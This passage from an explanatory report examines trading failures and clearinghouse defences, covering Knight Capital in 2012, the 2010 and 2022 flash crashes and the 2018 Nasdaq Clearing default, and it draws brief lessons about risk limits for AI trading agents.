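Knight cleared nearly all of its US share trades itself, through the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), the clearinghouse for US shares. So no separate clearing member had its own money at risk or a reason to set limits on Knight's trading.

In 2012, US share trades settled three business days after the trade (T+3), when the buyer paid and the seller delivered the shares. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Advance Notice to Accelerate its Trade Guaranty* (2016), NSCC calculated each member's margin from end-of-day positions, usually collected it by 10:00 the next morning, and generally began guaranteeing the trades at midnight that night. The last earlier change to the guarantee's timing that the notice cites was in 2001, so the same timetable very probably applied to Knight.

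| Time | Knight | NSCC |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 1 August, from 9:30 a.m. | Router builds the positions in 45 minutes | No margin yet due on these trades |
| Thursday 2 August, before 9:30 a.m. | Announces that it has sold out of them, losing about $440 million | |
| Thursday, about 10:00 a.m. | | Margin due on Wednesday's closing positions |
| Thursday, midnight | | Guarantee of Wednesday's trades begins |
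| Monday 6 August | Receives $400 million from investors | Wednesday's trades settle |

The whole loss therefore came before the regular margin deadline. NSCC could also call for margin during the day, but even an immediate call would not have stopped the router. Under the rules described in 2016, NSCC made such calls when a member's losses since the morning reached 100% of its volatility charge, the part of its margin meant to cover future price changes.

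The public record does not show whether NSCC made such a call to Knight, or how much it collected on Thursday. Knight Capital Group's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2012), states only that the company remained "in good standing" with NSCC's parent group and with the Options Clearing Corporation. The SEC's findings concern Knight's controls, not the clearinghouse's response.

### Why Knight did not default

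Knight's shareholders had much more to lose than HanMag's. Knight had $1.5 billion of equity at the end of June 2012, so the loss used up about 31% of it, whereas HanMag lost more than twice its capital.

Cash was the more urgent problem. The parent company's emergency fund held $294 million, and its subsidiaries had another $71 million in cash and similar assets. The total of $365 million was well short of the $460 million loss. Knight Capital Group had regularly tested whether it could survive two weeks of stress, including unexpected margin calls and operational failures. It had passed throughout the previous quarter, but its scenarios evidently did not include a failure this large.

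Selling the positions quickly avoided a second drain on cash. Suppose Knight had kept them, and that their value typically changed by 1% of the combined $6.65 billion in a day. NSCC aimed for 99% confidence and assumed it would need three days to close out a defaulter's positions, so the simple margin formula gives:

$6.65 billion × 0.01 × 2.33 × √3 ≈ $268 million

The 1% is an assumption, and NSCC's real model was more complex. But a charge of that size would have used up nearly all of the emergency pool before Knight paid anything towards the losses it had already incurred.

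The sale fixed the size of the loss but did not restore confidence in Knight. The brokers TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade temporarily stopped sending Knight their customers' orders, and Knight acknowledged "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. On 6 August it sold investors $400 million of preferred shares, which they could convert into about 73% of its common stock. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July.

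Knight Capital Group maintained that its brokerage businesses met their net capital requirements, the minimum liquid capital a US broker must hold, at all times, but the SEC later found "significant net capital problems". Both could be true if Knight came close to the minimum without breaching it. After the rescue, its main US broker had just over $300 million above the minimum. The group had just raised $400 million, so without that money the broker may have had little or no cushion.

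### What NSCC would have faced without the rescue

The timing of a Knight failure would have affected who bore the losses. If Knight had collapsed before midnight on Thursday, NSCC would not yet have guaranteed Wednesday's trades. Its rules allowed it to honour them anyway but did not require it to, so the firms that had traded with Knight might have had to bear the losses.

After midnight, NSCC would have borne the loss if Knight had defaulted. Knight had already sold the shares, so the clearinghouse would have faced a debt of up to about $440 million from the faulty trades, minus Knight's margin and anything Knight had already paid towards the loss. Closing out Knight's ordinary trades could have increased the loss.

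The other members would have covered any shortfall. NSCC pools its members' margin deposits in a clearing fund, which also serves as its default fund, so one member's deposit can pay for another's default. A Knight default could have spread to other clearinghouses. By the end of 2012, Knight Capital Americas, the group's US broker, was also a clearing member at the Options Clearing Corporation and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

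If Knight had failed while it still held the unwanted shares, NSCC, the clearinghouse, might have needed up to $3.5 billion in cash to pay the sellers. It would have recovered most of this by selling the shares, but it would have had to find the cash first.

### The market access rule

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to control the risks of doing so. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight's router failed. The broker must keep the main financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a client's promise to limit its own software is not enough. The rule also covers trades a broker makes with its own money.

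The financial limits require the broker to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance. The broker must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders | Limits and a monitoring screen with no power to block orders |
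| Checks that block mistaken and duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate check on what came out |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Reviews that did not consider a router malfunction |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply |

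The certificate was worded that way by accident. The chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements believed that Knight complied. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a firm can stop its own software. Comparing the number of orders entering and leaving the router would have been a much better safeguard.

In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had used test data to set prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system responsible but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

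Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case was the first the SEC brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

The rule is very useful for a firm running an AI trading agent because a capital limit works even if no one understands why the agent is trading. As long as the limit blocks orders automatically, it works equally well against a bug and a bad objective. But brokers choose their own limits, and a limit high enough for a large firm's normal business could still let an agent disrupt the price of a thinly traded stock.

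In 2014, NSCC responded to Knight's failure by introducing Limit Monitoring, a tool that alerts members when their trading approaches limits they have set. But the tool monitors trades only after they happen, and the SEC noted when approving it that members could decide whether to act on an alert. According to *Market Structure Risk Controls*, a 2021 report by NSCC's parent company, DTCC, exchanges representing about three-quarters of the US total added stronger controls in 2020. These can cancel a firm's waiting orders and reject new ones when it breaches a limit. Firms did not have to use them at that time, and DTCC argued for mandatory controls.

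### Faster settlement, and a guarantee that starts sooner

The United States shortened share settlement to two business days in 2017 and to one in May 2024. NSCC now guarantees fewer days of unsettled trades, so a defaulter has less time to build up losses. Members also post less margin for the same amount of trading.

The change also gives a firm in trouble less time to find money. Under today's timetable, Knight's trades would have settled on Thursday 2 August, four days before its rescuers paid. Knight might have needed much of the cash by Thursday even under the old timetable, to meet margin calls, but under today's it would have had to cover the entire loss that day with its own money or emergency loans.

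Even with faster settlement, a program can still build a huge position within one morning. When the SEC reviewed NSCC's margin in March 2023, the clearinghouse still calculated each member's main requirement overnight and collected it at about 10:00 a.m.

A separate change has made NSCC more exposed to a failure like Knight's. It now guarantees a trade as soon as it has checked the details, instead of waiting until it has collected margin. This protects the firm on the other side of the trade much sooner, but until NSCC collects margin, it is guaranteeing trades for which it holds no specific collateral. NSCC calls this period the "coverage gap".

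To compensate, NSCC designed an extra margin charge based on how much each member's portfolio had changed from day to day over the previous 100 days. That works for a firm whose trading regularly swings, but it would have raised little in advance from a firm that had 100 ordinary days and then one morning of runaway trading. NSCC also proposed to lower the trigger for margin calls during the day from 100% of the volatility charge to 80%. The SEC approved a further NSCC charge in its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Intraday Volatility Charge* (2023).

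NSCC's 2016 proposal also included a different way to allocate losses from trades like HanMag's. If a member defaulted after trading at prices far from the market, the firms on the other side of those trades would cover any resulting loss to NSCC, in proportion to their gains. In Korea, this approach would have made Cassia Capital cover much of the loss instead of the other members. It would have done little in Knight's case, where most of the damage probably came from too many trades at ordinary market prices.

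## The flash crashes of May 2010 and May 2022: price damage without a default

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake, and an index of continental European shares fell about 4%. The sellers could pay in both cases, so no clearinghouse had to use its default waterfall. Much of the harm fell on people who happened to trade while prices were distorted.

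### Nineteen minutes of automated selling

Markets were already nervous on 6 May 2010 because of the Greek debt crisis. At about 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began selling E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The manager sold 75,000 contracts to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio against a fall in prices. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, called the sale a genuine hedge in its reply to regulators. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, which was near 1,100, so the sale came to about $4.1 billion.

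An algorithm did the selling. It was programmed to target sales equal to 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to the September 2010 final report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

That rule made the algorithm trade faster as market volume rose. According to figures in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), about 14,800 E-mini contracts a minute traded between 2:30 and 2:35, and about 49,500 a minute between 2:40 and 2:45. At 9% of volume, the algorithm's target would have risen from about 1,330 contracts a minute to about 4,460.

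Volume was high, but not many traders wanted to keep what they bought. By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors reducing their holdings, including the fund, had sold about 80,000 in total, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000. That left some 30,000 contracts for short-term traders to hold.

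Many of those short-term traders were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell constantly but hold very little at any moment. Andrei Kirilenko, then an economist at the CFTC, and his colleagues studied them in *The Flash Crash*. They used records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the previous three days, and the researchers concluded that these firms did not cause the crash.

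But high-frequency traders couldn't absorb the imbalance either. According to the regulators' final report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the low but ended up holding only about 200 more than they started with, because they were mostly passing the same contracts around. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who move in and out of the market as opportunities arise eventually took on the unwanted contracts in return for a much lower price.

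Some buyers left the market. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) confirmed that several accounts of the most active traders stopped trading between 2:42 and 2:45 p.m. An AI trading agent might do the same if its designers told it to stop whenever prices looked unlike its training data. Stopping would be sensible for one firm, but it would deepen the fall in prices if many firms did it at once.

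The E-mini reached its low of 1,056 at 2:45:28, when CME's computers paused trading for five seconds. The price began to rise when trading resumed, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

### Shares at one cent

The fall spread to shares because many traders deal in both markets and keep their prices in line. About 86% of US-listed securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. The rest fell further, and about 200 fell nearly to zero. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

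On 6 May 2010, some Accenture shares traded at one cent, although nobody thought they were worth so little. Exchange rules required market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share, to post a buying price at all times, but the price did not have to be realistic. A firm that wanted to stop buying could post a "stub quote" of one cent and assume that nobody would accept it. When the genuine offers to buy ran out that day, orders to sell at any price traded against the stub quotes.

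Some of those orders were probably stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a share falls to a chosen price. Small investors often use them to limit losses. An ordinary stop-loss order guarantees a sale but not a price, so it could turn a modest loss into an almost total one.

The exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. FOW reported that over 20,000 trades were cancelled and that many others at depressed prices stood. If a share cost $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold at $15 got it back, while one who sold at $17 lost $23 and had no remedy. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of assets and trade like shares, made up about 70% of the securities with cancelled trades.

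Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a trader bought that share at $15 and immediately resold it at $30, cancelling only the first trade would leave the trader owing a share that had gone back up to $40. Clark and Ranjan (2011), in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, found that some exchanges preferred to correct the price of a bad trade, while others cancelled it. Traders had between 8 and 30 minutes to report an error, depending on the exchange and product.

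NSCC, the clearinghouse for US shares, delayed its end-of-day processing on 6 May 2010 because so many trades were cancelled. CME cancelled no stock-index futures trades.

### Margin arrived after the recovery

CME's clearinghouse collected $4.07 billion of variation margin from losing members at the end of the day and paid it to the winners. About $2.90 billion was for clients' positions and $1.17 billion for members' own. The total covers everything CME cleared, and some of it reflects the ordinary fall in prices before the crash. Clearinghouses for shares and options demanded substantially more collateral the next morning. Every member paid on time.

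The CFTC and SEC do not mention any margin call during the crash. There may have been one, but the agencies described payments at both the futures and the securities clearinghouses, so they would probably have mentioned an emergency call.

A margin call would have been too late in any case. If CME had issued one when the E-mini hit its low and demanded payment within an hour, the money would have been due at about 3:45, long after most of the fall had reversed.

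The margin call would also have gone to the wrong firms. The fund had sold futures, so it gained on those contracts as the price fell. The traders who had bought from it were losing money, and they were providing demand that the market lacked. Asking them for cash might have pushed some to sell too.

Initial margin would not have slowed the fund down. Using the simple formula, with daily volatility of 1.5% and a one-day close-out period, the fund would have needed:

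$4.125 billion × 0.015 × 2.33 ≈ $144 million

That is less than 0.2% of its portfolio. The formula also ignores how fast a trader builds a position. The regulators' final report mentions an earlier sale in which the same fund took more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. At the same volatility, the fund would have owed the same margin on the finished position whether it took five hours or 19 minutes, even though the difference in speed mattered a great deal to everyone else.

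Margin matters more when a fall lasts. During the global sell-off of 5 August 2024, one large European bank's total margin calls tripled, according to *Margin calls jumped threefold as global markets sold off*, a report in *Risk*. Clearing brokers reported no client defaults, but the calls revived complaints that margin rises at the worst time.

### Why a five-second pause helped

CME's pause, called stop logic, detects chain reactions among stop-loss orders. A sale lowers the price and triggers a stop-loss order, which lowers the price again and triggers another. If the next set of these orders would push the E-mini more than six points (about 0.6% at the time) beyond the current price, the system stops matching trades. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders.

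The pause gives buyers time to notice that the price is unusually low and place orders before the next sale. It works no matter how much money the seller has, which mattered here because the fund could pay but the market was short of buyers.

The timing on 6 May is good evidence that the pause helped. The E-mini stopped falling when trading paused, orders to buy and sell were more balanced five seconds later, and the price rose even though the fund was still selling. Still, this is one event, and buyers might have arrived anyway. The pause also drove away several of the most active accounts, which stopped trading within seconds of it and came back only later.

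CME had other protections that did not stop the fall. Its price band rejected any order to sell more than 12 points (about 1.1%) below the last trade. The band moved down with the market, so the price could fall 5% in small steps. A separate limit capped each order at 2,000 contracts, but the fund's algorithm sold in much smaller orders.

The circuit breaker for the whole US stock market did not trigger either. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which was down about 9% at its worst. The first threshold today is a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which was down more than 8% at its low on 6 May, so the current rule would have halted all US share trading, though only after most of the index's fall.

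### When only one exchange slows down

CME could pause the E-mini because the contract traded only on CME's system. US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues at once. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1% of trading in its listed shares in 2005 but only 25.1% in 2009.

NYSE had its own way to slow trading in a share whose price was moving too fast. On 6 May 2010, other venues kept trading, so orders could go to them instead. CME Group suggested that such differences between stock exchanges caused the crash.

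| Share | NYSE slows trading | Lowest price | When the low came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 83 seconds after |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 104 seconds after |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | Nearly five minutes before |

The first two fit CME's explanation, but 3M does not, because it hit its low before NYSE slowed trading in it. CME also had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges. The CFTC and SEC reported in May 2010 that some people thought NYSE's slowdown had sent orders to venues with too few buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to return.

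Regulators responded by making a trading pause in a share apply across all US exchanges and private trading venues. They introduced circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010 and replaced them from 2013 with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down". These are more useful than a pause on one exchange, but on 24 August 2015 the prices of many ETFs again diverged from the value of the shares they held.

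Splitting trading across exchanges also makes a dangerous trader harder to spot. Clark and Ranjan interviewed staff at five exchanges, and only one offered limits on the position a firm could build during the day, which were optional. If a firm sold $1 trillion of shares on one exchange, a staff member asked, "how do I know they didn't buy $1 trillion on another?" At one options exchange, staff said credit risk was the clearinghouse's concern. As the HanMag and Knight cases show, the clearinghouse may not act on that risk until the trading is over.

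### Who or what caused the 2010 crash

The final CFTC and SEC report treated the fund's algorithm as the trigger. CME Group denied that the E-mini market was to blame and defended the fund's sale as ordinary hedging. The preliminary report partly supports CME, because the fund and others had made hedges of similar size before. But those earlier hedges do not show that a large sale is safe at every speed and in every market.

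Eric Hunsader, head of the market-data firm Nanex, called the fund's algorithm a red herring in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, which used up the buy orders at all ten visible price levels. His explanation is partly compatible with the regulators', because the fund's selling could have weakened the market and the resale could then have set off the final drop. Errors and delays in market data may also have given traders a good reason to stop buying.

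In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with manipulating the E-mini on the day of the crash and at other times. He had used software to place large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall doubted that he had contributed to the crash, according to FindKnowDo. They argued that regulators were wrong to treat the crash as a fluke with a simple cause.

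The dispute over Sarao matters for margin because an order that a trader cancels before it trades creates no position. A spoofer can therefore influence prices with orders far larger than his collateral would support if they traded.

### Citigroup, 2022: 58 million in the wrong box

The 2022 crash has a much clearer beginning. According to a reconstruction by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on the morning of 2 May, a British bank holiday. The sale was meant to offset part of the risk from a client's trade.

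According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their dollar value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million of shares.

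A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all at once. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stopped | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248bn | $196bn |
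| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Orders suspended after selling began | $163bn | About $25bn |

The selling algorithm worked as designed. It split each order into small pieces to sell over the whole day, which prevented a far worse crash. It still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about $100 million a minute. At that rate, the intended $58 million sale would have taken about 35 seconds.

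The MSCI Europe ex UK index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA said only that the sales "coincided" with the drop, but given the timing, they very likely caused much of it.

Citigroup's monitoring did not stop the sales. The team that normally watched the desk's orders had handed the job to another desk because staff were on leave. That desk searched the news for the cause of the market's fall and did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 a.m., when a risk screen showed a large and rapidly growing bet against European shares, and cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10. A separate monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes later.

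### What could have stopped it

Citigroup lost $48 million, which it could easily afford. The FCA describes no margin call, and one would probably have come too late, as at HanMag and Knight. A clearinghouse would have seen only the shares already sold, while most of the danger was in orders still waiting inside Citigroup's computers. The sales were also spread over exchanges in 13 countries, served by several clearinghouses, so no one outside the firm saw the whole basket.

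Citigroup did have that view, and its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA found that one would have prevented the incident entirely.

Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. Limits that people loosen in a crisis often stay loose because nobody has an urgent reason to tighten them.

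The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is responsible for the safety of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). It was the PRA's first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers that advised the PRA. The fines give banks a reason to improve their controls, but they do not repay investors who sold shares during the drop.

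The case is relevant to AI trading agents even though a person made the mistake. If an agent can dismiss soft warnings, they would protect it no better than they protected the trader. As with Knight's router, the best protection is an automatic limit on total trading.

The level of the limit matters too. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup gave its London desk the $4 billion basket limit, cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and blocked any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading. The basket limit alone would be a weak defence, because $4 billion is nearly three times the amount that disrupted European markets in 2022. A mistaken sale of $3 billion would pass it, and the limits on individual orders would have to catch it.

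## Nasdaq Clearing, 2018: a concentrated position that cost more than its margin

In September 2018 the Norwegian trader Einar Aas defaulted on a bet about electricity prices. Closing out his position cost €114 million more than the collateral he had posted. Other members of Nasdaq Clearing, the Swedish clearinghouse for Nordic power futures, had to cover €107 million of the shortfall.

Aas made his trades deliberately, and no algorithm failed. He met every margin call in the week before his default. The case shows what can happen after any trader, human or machine, defaults with a position too large for its market.

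### A bet that two prices would converge

Aas traded futures on Nordic and German electricity. He bet that the gap between the two prices, called the spread, would narrow, so he bought the cheaper Nordic futures and sold the more expensive German ones. If the prices rose or fell together, his gains on one side would roughly cancel his losses on the other. He would lose heavily only if the spread widened.

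On Monday 10 September, the spread on the following year's contracts widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and 99% of daily changes had been below €1. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) attributes the move to weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy.

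The spread had also widened on each of the previous five trading days, by a total of €2.65, so Aas had already been paying variation margin before the big move. That must have left him with less cash to meet it.

An AI trading agent trained on the spread's history since 2011 would have seen no daily change above €1.60. It might well have learned that very large bets on the spread were safe.

### No bank between the trader and the clearinghouse

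Aas was a clearing member himself, so no bank or broker guaranteed his trades. FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018) attributes his direct membership partly to his wealth and experience. He had traded power for more than a decade, and tax records for 2016 showed him as Norway's biggest taxpayer. Jeff Sprecher, head of the rival exchange group ICE, said that direct membership had removed a layer of defence.

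Sweden's financial regulator later examined how Nasdaq Clearing chose its members. Finansinspektionen's *Varning och sanktionsavgift* (2021) found that Aas was the only individual among them. Each member's minimum capital requirement depended on its membership category, not on the size of its positions. Nasdaq Clearing checked members' capital once a year, using their latest annual accounts. Aas had been increasing his position for months before the default, and a yearly check could easily miss the change.

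Norway's financial regulator had also set position limits for these products, and it confirmed that Aas was within them when he defaulted. It later censured Nasdaq's Oslo exchange for poorly monitoring its members and those limits, BusinessDay reported.

### Why the margin was too small

Nasdaq Clearing set margin on Aas's futures to cover 99.2% of two-day price moves over the previous year, plus a buffer equal to 25% of that year's largest two-day move. According to BIS, it then gave him a 50% discount because Nordic and German prices usually moved together.

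Suppose each side of the bet needed €10 million of margin on its own. With the discount, the trader would post €10 million for both. That is more than enough if the two prices rise or fall together. But if each price moves against the trader by the full amount its margin was meant to cover, the loss is €20 million, twice the collateral.

After the discount, Aas's margin covered a change of about €4 in the spread. That was two and a half times the largest daily change since 2011, so a longer price history alone would probably not have raised the figure much. Monday's move was 39% larger than the model was built to cover (*Risk* magazine, *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up*). Other members' margin also fell short. Nasdaq reported 49 margin breaches in its public disclosures as of the end of September (*Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches*).

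A 39% overshoot explains only a small part of the €114 million. Another *Risk* report, *Nasdaq auction failure ignites anti-clearing backlash*, gives an estimate of €60 million for Aas's margin. If that covered a €4 move, each further euro cost him about €15 million:

loss on Monday ≈ 5.56 × €15 million ≈ €83 million

shortfall ≈ €83 million − €60 million = €23 million

This calculation is rough, because the margin figure is an estimate and Aas's contracts also covered other periods. It leaves about €91 million, which must have been lost to price moves after Monday or spent on persuading other firms to take over the risk.

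Aas reportedly held half the open interest (the contracts outstanding) in the spread. Nasdaq Clearing said his portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin in its commodity service. Both figures can be right, because his position was small for the clearinghouse but very large for the market where the clearinghouse had to get rid of it.

Clearinghouses can allow for this with a concentration charge (also called a liquidity charge), which is extra margin on a position that is large compared with normal trading. One way to set it is to assume a longer close-out period. The $100 million futures position in the first worked example needed $4.94 million of margin for a two-day close-out. If the market could absorb it only over ten days, the same formula would require:

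$100 million × 0.015 × 2.33 × √10 ≈ $11.05 million

The formula overstates the risk by ignoring that the position shrinks as the clearinghouse sells it, but it also leaves out how far those sales push the price down, which understates the risk.

BIS found that Aas paid no additional margin for the size of his position, even though trading in Nordic power had been shrinking for a decade. Hester Serafini, who ran ICE's US clearinghouse, told an industry conference that her firm would have charged enough extra to cover the loss. She worked for a competitor and spoke with hindsight, so her claim is hard to test. By the estimates above, covering the loss would have taken about €174 million of margin, nearly three times what Aas posted. At that margin rate, his collateral would have supported only about a third of the position.

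A concentration charge would restrain an AI agent in the same way, whatever the agent's reasons for building the position. But a trader can split a position across several clearinghouses, and each clearinghouse can charge only for the part it can see.

The 2008 default of the US bank Lehman Brothers shows how much the market affects the cost of closing out a defaulter's positions. Lehman had $9 trillion of interest rate swaps at a London clearinghouse, measured by the amounts used to calculate the payments. Closing them out used only about a third of Lehman's margin. The portfolio was fairly balanced and the market for such swaps was even larger, so the clearinghouse could hedge the portfolio and sell it over several weeks.

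### Two auctions in two days

| 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 10 September | Nasdaq Clearing calls for more margin during the day, and Aas fails to pay in full |
| Tuesday 11 September, 8:20 a.m. | Nasdaq Clearing declares him in default |
| Tuesday morning | The first auction fails |
| Wednesday 12 September, evening | The second auction succeeds |
| Thursday 13 September | Nasdaq Clearing tells members to refill the default fund |
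| Monday 17 September | Members finish refilling it |

In a default auction, a clearinghouse asks other firms to bid for a defaulter's positions. Daily settlement has already dealt with past gains and losses on futures, so bidders mainly state how much they want to be paid for taking on the risk.

Nasdaq Clearing invited four of the 166 members in its commodity market to bid: the utilities Uniper, Statkraft, Fortum and Vattenfall. It said it chose firms likely to be able to bid on a large part of the position, and that a closed auction would avoid extreme market moves. *Risk*'s *Hammer horror* reports that market participants believe Nasdaq set a reserve price, the worst price it would accept, for the first auction. Vattenfall reportedly won the second. Nasdaq did not disclose the winning price.

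Accounts of the hedging differ. *Hammer horror* reports that Nasdaq Clearing placed no hedges before the first auction because it feared moving an illiquid market, but made some trades to reduce risk before the second. Marcus Addison, head of default management at the German clearinghouse Eurex, said Nasdaq tried to hedge first and turned to an auction when that failed. In both accounts, bidders on Tuesday morning faced most of the risk of a very large position in a market that had just made a record move.

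Such a loss can be larger when few firms bid. Suppose each firm would take over a position for some payment between €50 million and €150 million, with all amounts in that range equally likely. The cheapest firm only has to beat the next cheapest, so the clearinghouse pays about the second-lowest price. That price averages €90 million with four bidders and €60 million with 19, so the smaller auction would cost the clearinghouse €30 million more on average.

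A power trader at one of the losing bidders told *Risk* that the winner probably hedged quickly and "made a fortune". That is a rival's suspicion, but it explains why members that Nasdaq had not invited to bid were angry. They were paying for the loss and had no chance to reduce it.

Small auctions also have a serious argument in their favor, because every firm that sees the portfolio learns what the clearinghouse needs to trade, and a firm that doesn't win can use that knowledge to trade against it. Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW bought many of Lehman's futures positions in 2008, said that bidders charge more when they know many others have seen the portfolio. Aas's portfolio was also hard to hedge, and few firms could have absorbed it. Still, the first auction failed with only four bidders, so Nasdaq had good reason to look for more before the second.

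AI agents could make this problem worse if many of them held similar positions, because the firms best able to bid for a failed agent's portfolio might already own the same contracts and want to sell them.

### The members pay, then refill the fund

The loss went down the default waterfall as follows.

| Resource | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's own collateral and fund contribution | Not disclosed | All |
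| Clearinghouse's first layer of capital | €7m | €7m |
| Other members' commodity default fund | €166m | €107m |
| Clearinghouse's second layer of capital | About €19m | None |
| Default fund shared by all its services | Not disclosed | None |

Nasdaq Clearing used its own money before its members', unlike the Korea Exchange in 2013, but that money covered only about 6% of the loss. European rules based the minimum contribution on the clearinghouse's own required capital, not on the size of the default fund. Nasdaq Clearing contributed slightly more than the minimum and divided the money among its services.

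The waterfall served its main purpose by absorbing the whole loss with money left over, and the market stayed open throughout. Members cleared an average of 6.3 terawatt-hours of Nordic power a day just after the default, up from 5.4 in the first 11 days of the month.

But the default fund had lost nearly two-thirds of its money and had to be ready for another default. The surviving members therefore had to restore it, a duty called replenishment. Each had to pay in about 68.2% of its previous contribution. Buli reported for Reuters that members had two business days to pay or face default themselves. The members included municipalities and companies they owned, which had taken no part in Aas's bet.

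All the members paid on time. The deadline would be much more dangerous if several members failed in the same week, because the remaining members would need cash for the fund just as falling prices increased their margin calls. Nasdaq Clearing reduced the strain by adding about €19 million of its own money for 90 days, to be used before the rest of the fund. It also arranged that the members' new contributions would be used last.

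The members eventually lost much less than €107 million. Nasdaq Clearing later paid them about €20 million and told Finansinspektionen that their final losses were 250 to 350 million Swedish kronor (roughly €24 million to €33 million). Money recovered from Aas presumably accounts for much of the difference, since under the rules any recoveries went to members first. The other members had still provided a large sum at very short notice.

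Chris Perkins of Citigroup called the default a breakdown of the principle that "the defaulter pays". Higher margin would have kept more of the loss with Aas, but it would also raise the cost of trading for every member, including those who use futures to hedge against changes in power prices. A concentration charge is a better compromise than a general increase in margin because it falls mainly on the traders whose positions would be hardest to sell.

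### What the regulators found, and what changed

In a 14 September 2018 statement carried by Mondo Visione, Nasdaq called the price move a "Black Swan" event and said an auction had closed all the positions within 48 hours. The Swedish investigation found that the positions had not been closed. The auction winner had agreed to new contracts that offset most of the risk of Aas's positions instead of buying them, and Nasdaq Clearing kept both the positions and the new contracts until it transferred them to another firm in June 2019.

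Finansinspektionen ruled that this broke a European ban on clearinghouses investing in derivatives except for the time needed to reduce the risk from a default. It also found the statements about closing the positions misleading. Nasdaq Clearing replied that the two sets of contracts cancelled each other out, and that selling only the offsetting set would have brought the original risk back.

The remaining risk seems to have been small. When Nasdaq Clearing transferred the contracts, the margin required for them under its own model was only €1.15 million, according to a judgment by Stockholm's administrative court of appeal, Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022). The court still upheld the finding of a breach. It also agreed that the clearinghouse had not made sure its members had enough money for their positions, which is the more important finding for this case.

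Finansinspektionen gave Nasdaq Clearing a warning and fined it 300 million kronor. The appeal court cut the fine to 250 million, and Sweden's highest administrative court declined to hear a further appeal (Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine* (2021)).

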